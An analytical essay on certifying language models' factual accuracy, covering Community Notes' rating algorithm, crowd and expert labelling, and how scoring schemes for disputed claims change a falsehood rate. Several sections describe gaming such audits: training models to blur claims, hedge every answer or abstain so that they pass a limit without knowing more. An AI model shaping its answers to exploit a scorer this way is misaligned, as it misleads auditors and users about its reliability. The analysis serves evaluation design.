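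| Note | "Helpful" among the 80 | "Helpful" among the 20 | "Helpful" overall | iₙ | fₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| C | 100% | None of them rated it | 100% | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |

Note A is the least popular but the only one that X publishes. For note B, the equations are 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for the larger group and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the smaller one, so iₙ is 0.3. Note C has only the first equation, which many pairs of values satisfy. The penalty on iₙ is five times as heavy as the penalty on fₙ, so the model assigns five-sixths of the support to viewpoint. A note therefore needs support from raters who usually disagree, because approval from one side could mean only that the note suits that side.

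According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's official model represents each rater's viewpoint as a single number. Raters with opposite numbers have usually disagreed along one dimension, which may reflect American party politics better than, say, a religious dispute in India. They may also share a mistaken belief unrelated to that dimension.

### Accurate notes, and notes nobody sees

The notes seem accurate on at least one subject. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study of 205 randomly chosen notes about COVID-19 vaccines. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 98% of the notes accurate, according to Laprevotte. Vaccines are a favourable subject because specialists agree on many of the facts that people dispute online. The study also could not show how many false posts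 had no note.

X publishes 9% of Community Notes, an average of 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, reports publication rates of 8.9% for notes written by people and 18.0% for those written by AI. Fortune (2025) reports that the rate for notes in English fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025.

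A good note can go unpublished because it has too few ratings. The penalty on iₙ has roughly the same effect as starting every note with nine ratings of zero. After allowing for raters' leniency and viewpoints, a note with 10 ratings therefore needs an average of 0.76 to reach the threshold, while a note with 100 needs only 0.44. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed all the other core checks and found that about a third had a high enough average but too few ratings.

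Laprevotte also tested an alternative rule, which publishes a note if its support is at least as strong as that for five notes X published earlier. In a replay of ten months of data, the rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had published. Among users whom X had asked to rate notes at random, 86% of ratings for the added notes were "helpful", compared with 91% for the notes X had published. That suggests X withholds many useful notes, though a note rated "helpful" is not necessarily accurate.

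The missing notes are also skewed by subject. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm withheld a substantial share of helpful notes. The rule that keeps out one-sided notes makes agreement hardest to reach on the subjects where people most need a correction.

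An auditor therefore cannot treat a post without a note as true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied posts that users had asked X's AI assistant, Grok, to verify. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Even if many of Grok's verdicts are wrong, most false posts in the sample probably had no visible note. X's rules also forbid displaying notes that confirm a post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on these posts, and X showed none.

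### Small crowds and fact-checkers

Community Notes volunteers choose what to rate, so their ratings are not a controlled test of how well crowds judge facts. Allen and colleagues ran such a test with 207 news articles that three professional fact-checkers had researched. They had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of articles from only the headline and opening. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups correlated with the fact-checkers' average as strongly as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other.

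This is a good result for people who had read only a few lines, but it does not mean the crowd is as reliable as a fact-checker. An average of three ratings contains less random error than a single rating, so other ratings tend to correlate with it more strongly. If three fact-checkers' ratings correlate at 0.6 with each other, the ratings of a fourth, equally good fact-checker would correlate at about 0.7 with their average. The fact-checkers also disagreed with each other often, so matching them is a modest standard.

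The headlines came from ordinary news, but many claims in AI answers concern technical subjects, where laypeople may know little and may all make the same mistake. Balancing a crowd politically can cancel out opposing biases, but it can't correct for ignorance that both sides share.

### Objections and replies

In 1940, nearly every biologist would have rated "Human body cells have 48 chromosomes" as true. A soft label would have recorded almost unanimous support for a false claim, and that agreement would not have made the claim true. Perspectivists can accept this, since a soft label can record what raters chose without implying that they were right. The objection applies at least as strongly to a majority vote, which treats the most popular answer as correct. Relying on a single expert doesn't solve the problem either, since specialists in DeepFact missed planted errors. Ratings are evidence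 about a fact, and support across viewpoints is better evidence than support from one side because political bias is less likely to explain it.

Readers may still misread a 60–40 split as meaning that a claim is 60% true, or that it has a 60% chance of being true. Because raters had to choose one answer, the split also does not show whether they hold opposing views or share the same doubt. An auditor can turn shares into probabilities by checking old ratings of claims that later evidence has settled. If 60% of raters had called each of 50 such claims true, and 45 proved to be true, then a 60% share from similar raters on similar claims would suggest a probability of about 90%. For claims that nobody ever settles, the auditor can report only the share.

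**The result also depends on who is asked.** Suppose that 80% of cardiologists and 40% of the public call a claim about heart disease false. A pool with equal numbers of each would give 60%, which describes neither group. Pollsters deal with this problem by defining the population and reporting groups separately. Auditors can do the same, but they also have to decide whose ratings matter. Ordinary readers are the right population for a question about how readers understand a word. But cardiologists' ratings should carry more weight on the heart disease claim, because the public's ratings mostly show what the public has heard.

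**Keeping every rating keeps raters' mistakes as well as their views.** If raters make mistakes 5% of the time, a plainly true claim will get a soft label of about 95% true and 5% false, and so will a claim that 5% of careful raters reject. Basile and colleagues list telling mistakes from real disagreement as an open problem. Auditors can have the dissenters rate the claim again, or screen out careless raters, as long as the screening doesn't penalize honest dissent.

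In September 2022, Community Notes began to reward volunteers whose ratings matched a note's final status. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. They conclude that raters were conforming to the expected outcome. Twitter also revised its rating form and changed owner in October 2022, which may have contributed. Still, the incentive is bad for an audit that needs independent judgments. ChaosNLI's method is safer, because Nie and colleagues tested raters only on items with a near-unanimous answer and left them free to disagree on the rest.

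Finally, **someone who certifies a model must still decide** whether it passes, even with a full spread of ratings. X must likewise either show a note or withhold it, however finely its model weighs the ratings. Perspectivism is compatible with a verdict, and the weak version explicitly allows researchers to reduce many ratings to one label. An auditor can publish the full spread along with the rule for turning it into verdicts, such as counting a claim as false only if at least two-thirds of expert raters call it false. As with a graded scale, readers who want a stricter rule can then apply their own.

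## What each labelling scheme does to a certified falsehood rate

This section compares the four labelling schemes using a hypothetical audit. A public agency will buy a language model only if an auditor certifies that at most 2% of its claims are false. The auditor samples 1,000 claims. Every careful rater would call 890 of them true and 10 false. The other 100 are disputed, and each rater has a 40% chance of calling any one of them false, independently of the other raters. The raters make no careless mistakes, so only the labelling scheme affects the result.

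### One audit, six falsehood rates

| Scheme | Calculation | Falsehood rate | Within the 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, ties go to "true" | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% | Yes |
| Abstention, undecided claims left out | 10 / (1,000 − 100) | 1.1% | Yes |
| Forced choice, majority of three raters | (10 + 100 × 0.352) / 1,000 | 4.5% | No |
| Soft labels | (10 + 100 × 0.4) / 1,000 | 5.0% | No |
| Graded scale, disputed claims score one half | (10 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 | 6.0% | No |
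| Forced choice, ties go to "false" | (10 + 100) / 1,000 | 11.0% | No |

When three raters vote, they mark a disputed claim false if exactly two of them call it false, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, so they mark about 35 of the 100 disputed claims false.

Except for abstention, every scheme in the table follows one formula:

falsehood rate = f + qd

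Here f is the share of clearly false claims (1%), d is the share of disputed claims (10%), and q is the fraction of disputed claims that the scheme counts as false. The model passes only if q is at most 0.1. The abstention scheme divides by only the 900 decided claims, which gives a rate of 1.1%. That rate is misleading unless the auditor also reports that 10% of the claims got no verdict.

The falsehood rate under majority voting also depends on panel size. One rater per claim gives an expected rate of 5.0%, three give 4.5%, 31 give about 2.3% and 101 give about 1.2%, because a larger panel more reliably reproduces the 60% majority for "true". An auditor could turn a fail into a pass by hiring more raters, even though 40% of them would still reject each of these "true" verdicts. If raters instead had a 60% chance of saying "false", larger panels would push the rate towards 11%. The expected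 soft-label rate stays at 5.0% however many people rate each claim.

The choice of scheme can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model with 15 clear falsehoods and 20 disputed claims has a higher falsehood rate than the first when ties go to "true" (1.5% against 1.0%), but a much lower one when ties go to "false" (3.5% against 11.0%). The first model has the lower rate only if q is below 1/16.

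### Sampling error and labelling spread

A larger sample makes each of these rates more precise. For a rate r and a sample of n claims, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n), so using 100 times as many claims reduces it to a tenth. The table assumes that a larger sample would contain the same proportions of true, false and disputed claims.

| Scheme | 95% interval, 1,000 claims | 95% interval, 10,000 claims |
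|---|---|---|
| Ties go to "true" | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Majority of three | 3.4% to 6.0% | 4.1% to 4.9% |
| Ties go to "false" | 9.2% to 13.1% | 10.4% to 11.6% |

The gap between the lowest and highest rates is ten percentage points in both columns. It equals the disputed share d, which does not depend on n, so a sample of 10,000 claims would only let the auditor estimate the gap more precisely.

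Sampling error can still determine the result in a close case. A strict agency might require the whole interval to lie below 2%. Under the abstention scheme, the interval for 900 decided claims ends at about 2.03%, so the model would narrowly fail. Doubling the sample would bring the upper end down to about 1.7%.

The labelling spread narrows only when disputed claims are settled. If further evidence settled 60 of the 100 disputed claims, 54 as true and 6 as false, the possible rates would run from 1.6% to 5.6%, a much smaller range that still includes the limit.

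In real tests too, evaluators' choices can matter more than differences between models. When Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training models to be more factual, they checked claims in biographies first against web search results, then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Switching to Wikipedia lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for the methods that produced long answers, and changed their ranking. Almost none of the methods improved significantly on the untrained model. Amatya and colleagues warn against certifying a system's factual reliability on such scores alone.

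### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A company that knows the scoring rule can train its model to score well under it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests already encourage models to guess. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so it should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining.

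Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

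In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 4,326 factual questions. As a simple safeguard, they had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its answers conflicted. This reduced errors but made every model look worse under ordinary scoring. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero.

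Stating a penalty for mistakes does not always change how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed it by less than one percentage point. The larger models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models rarely abstained on a set of school mathematics problems even when they lost 100 points for a mistake, though such models get most of those problems right. An auditor who sees many abstentions therefore cannot assume that they reflect the model's estimated chance of being wrong.

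A falsehood rate rewards an AI for saying less, unless the auditor also scores completeness. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) compares rankings based on the share of claims that the data support with rankings that also penalise missing facts. The two rankings disagree in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

Penalties for wrong answers do not solve the problem of disputed claims. The *Nature* paper deliberately sets vague claims aside and treats every answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, but a vague answer does not fit neatly into any of these groups.

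### Lowering the rate by blurring claims

Suppose an earlier version of the audited model made 1,000 precise claims, of which 950 were true and 50 false. Its developer then trained it to be vague about the 100 claims it was least sure of, 60 of them true and 40 false. "The tax raised 4.2 billion euros" became "The tax raised a substantial sum." The new version makes 890 clearly true claims, 10 clearly false ones and 100 vague ones, the same counts as in the worked audit.

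| Scheme | Before blurring | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Ties go to "true" | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Soft labels | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Ties go to "false" | 5.0% | 11.0% |

If a scheme labels ties "true", the developer gets a certificate for a model with no more knowledge than before. If a scheme labels them "false", the developer does better by having the model give 100 precise guesses, the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in ordinary tests.

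Soft labels appear neutral here only because the share of raters who reject the blurred claims matches the share of precise claims that were wrong. With blander wording that only 5% of raters reject, the rate would fall to 1.5%. Models already write this way, as in another claim that Abu Ahmad and colleagues quote: "Engineered materials with specific properties can meet the demands of targeted applications."

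Developers can automate the editing. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, built a tool that keeps each claim in an answer, makes it less specific or deletes it, depending on how well the evidence supports it. On 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4, the tool cut the unsupported share from 7.7% to 1.35%, which would be enough to meet a 2% limit. It deleted 620 claims and, judging by its score for retained detail, made only about 260 less specific. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, let the developer choose a target error rate, and their method picks a confidence threshold to match. In tests with five models, the measured error rate was usually close to the target.

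But leaving out doubtful details can be honest and useful. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Goren and colleagues point out that saying the telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true and still informative. In their tests, people and AI judges generally preferred the less specific answers.

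The auditor can separate this kind of editing from the harmful kind by asking whether raters can still check the claim. "She was born in 1897" is less precise than a full date, but it has a clear truth value, and a model that gets it right deserves credit. "The tax raised a substantial sum" has no clear truth value unless somebody decides what counts as substantial.

Auditors could also report how much detail a model provides. Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim about a person by how many people it fits:

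information = 1 − log(people who fit the claim) / log(all people)

The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. The measure works for facts about people and places but is hard to apply to a claim such as "Most countries tax sugary drinks", where nobody knows which cases fit.

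Hedging creates a similar dilemma. A model that writes "Eggs probably raise the risk of heart disease, but studies disagree" is more candid than one that leaves out the doubt. If auditors label the claim false with or without the hedge, the developer gains nothing from the candour and may prefer a model that avoids the subject. If they never label a hedged claim false, the developer has a reason to make the model hedge every claim.

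Training against errors can already have this effect. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, before and after training on an AI judge's preferences. The share of its responses with at least one hedge, such as "likely" or "appears to be", rose from 79% to 98% on one test, from 77% to 100% on another and from 11% to 55% on a third. If every response contains a hedge, readers cannot use hedges to decide which responses to check.

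### Which falsehoods a standard should count

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard based on *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard concerns truth rather than honesty because judges can compare a statement with the world without working out what a model believes. An honesty standard could also reward developers whose models come to believe convenient falsehoods.

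One version of their procedure has two steps:

1. Evaluators with access to all the known evidence give the statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1. For a precise claim, this is the probability that it is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", it is a looser measure of accuracy. If a statement is ambiguous, the evaluators score each reading and weight it by how likely listeners are to understand it that way.
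2. A benchmark group of AI systems scores the same statement. It counts as a negligent falsehood only if both scores fall below a set threshold.

Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfidence on contested questions. Flatly stating that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count as negligent, unless the statement also acknowledged the disagreement. If 20 of the 100 disputed claims in the worked audit were flat statements like this and the other 80 met the standard, the falsehood rate would be 3.0% and the model would fail.

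Evans and colleagues recognise that developers might respond by adding caveats to every statement, but they expect users to find this irritating and choose other models. The experience with LLaVA is a reason for doubt, because an AI judge rewarded that model, and repeated hedging does not put off an AI judge as it would a user.

Evans and colleagues also want severe falsehoods to count for more than minor ones. A simple average of accuracy scores does not ensure this. In the worked audit, the 100 disputed claims, each scored one half, add five times as much to the rate as the 10 clear falsehoods. They suggest raising each claim's inaccuracy, 1 minus its score, to a power a, which reduces the weight of half-truths.

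| Power a | Weight of a disputed claim | Rate in the worked audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 1.6% |

Giving severe falsehoods more weight makes sense, but the ratings don't show whether *a* should be 2 or 4. The model passes only when *a* is 4.

The negligence test is better suited to assigning blame than to informing buyers. If every current AI system repeats the same mistake, the benchmark systems will give that mistake a high score and no developer will be negligent, even though users are misinformed. Evans and colleagues expect the standard to become stricter as AI systems improve, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

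### Who should judge

Evans and colleagues describe two roles for judges. *Certifiers* test a system before release, and *adjudicators* rule on statements that people challenge afterwards. Certifiers need full access to the system and a guarantee that the company will release the version they tested. Adjudicators can judge real conversations, but only if somebody has recorded them with enough context. Industry bodies, government agencies or decentralised groups like Wikipedia's editors could fill either role.

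The main danger is political capture, since whoever decides disputed claims could use that power for propaganda or censorship. In the worked audit, disputed claims outnumber clear falsehoods ten to one, so judges exercise most of their discretion on disputed claims. Evans and colleagues recommend that rules focus on egregious untruths, and that judges publish detailed reasons and keep many of their decisions provisional. Automatic checks could control costs by handling most statements, leaving full investigations for those where the likely outcome is unclear.

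### Four ways to report the result

An auditor could publish **a separate rate for clear falsehoods**, here 1.0%, which a developer would find hard to argue with. This takes extra ratings, because the auditor needs a test for "clear". If the test requires three raters to all say "false", about 6 of the 100 disputed claims will meet it by chance (0.4³ = 6.4%), and the rate will rise to 1.6%. With five raters, only about one will. But if each rater misses a clear falsehood 5% of the time, all five will agree on only 77% of the clear falsehoods. Critics can fairly object that this rate leaves out misleading half-truths and rewards blurring claims, and that the company will quote it alone in its advertisements. The auditor could let the company quote it only together with the disputed share.

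**The disputed share by kind** might be 30 contested claims, 45 vague or underspecified ones and 25 partly true ones. A developer can use this breakdown to see how often a model should word its claims more precisely and how often it should mention a disagreement. Sorting these 100 claims would add USD 750 to a bill of USD 7,500, at the USD 7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for three ratings, and raters may disagree about the kinds too. Developers could also complain that the share depends on the subject. A model that answers questions about nutrition will make more contested claims than one that answers questions about chemistry, however careful it is. Asking every model the same questions removes most of this unfairness, although a model can still avoid the difficult part of a question.

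**A range in place of one number** would run from 1.0% to 11.0%, the worst-case bounds if the disputed claims count as undecided. It is easy to calculate but often leaves the agency without an answer. A model clearly passes only if its false and disputed claims together make up at most 2% of the total, and clearly fails only if the clear falsehoods alone exceed 2%, so the audited model does neither. The upper end is arguably far-fetched, since it treats all 100 disputed claims as false although most raters would call each of them true. The auditor can show where opinion lies by marking the soft-label rate of 5.0% within the range, with a warning that it is a share of ratings and not an estimate of how many claims are false.

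**A tie-break rule fixed before the audit**, as in NewsBench, prevents anyone from choosing between 1.0% and 11.0% after seeing the ratings. The rule may work badly for a kind of claim that nobody foresaw, but a pilot on claims outside the sample makes this less likely. A more serious problem is that developers can train for a rule they know in advance. Kalai and colleagues want models to know the scoring rule so that they can weigh the risk of a mistake, but a developer who knows that ties go to "true" also knows that blurring claims can lower its falsehood rate. Companies could also choose an auditor with a favourable rule, unless the agency sets one rule for everybody.

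The agency could make blurring less attractive by setting two limits, such as at most 2% clearly false claims and at most 5% disputed ones. The earlier version of the model, with its 50 precise falsehoods, would exceed the first limit, and the blurred version would exceed the second. The 5% limit is as arbitrary as any other cut-off. A developer could also still meet both limits by training the model to leave out low-confidence claims.

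Auditors can make such omissions visible by reporting the number of claims and the abstention rate, as Amatya and colleagues advise. FLAME, one of the training methods they compared, raised a model's accuracy from 18.1% to 21.5% on the questions it attempted. But the model also declined more questions, and its accuracy on the full set fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.
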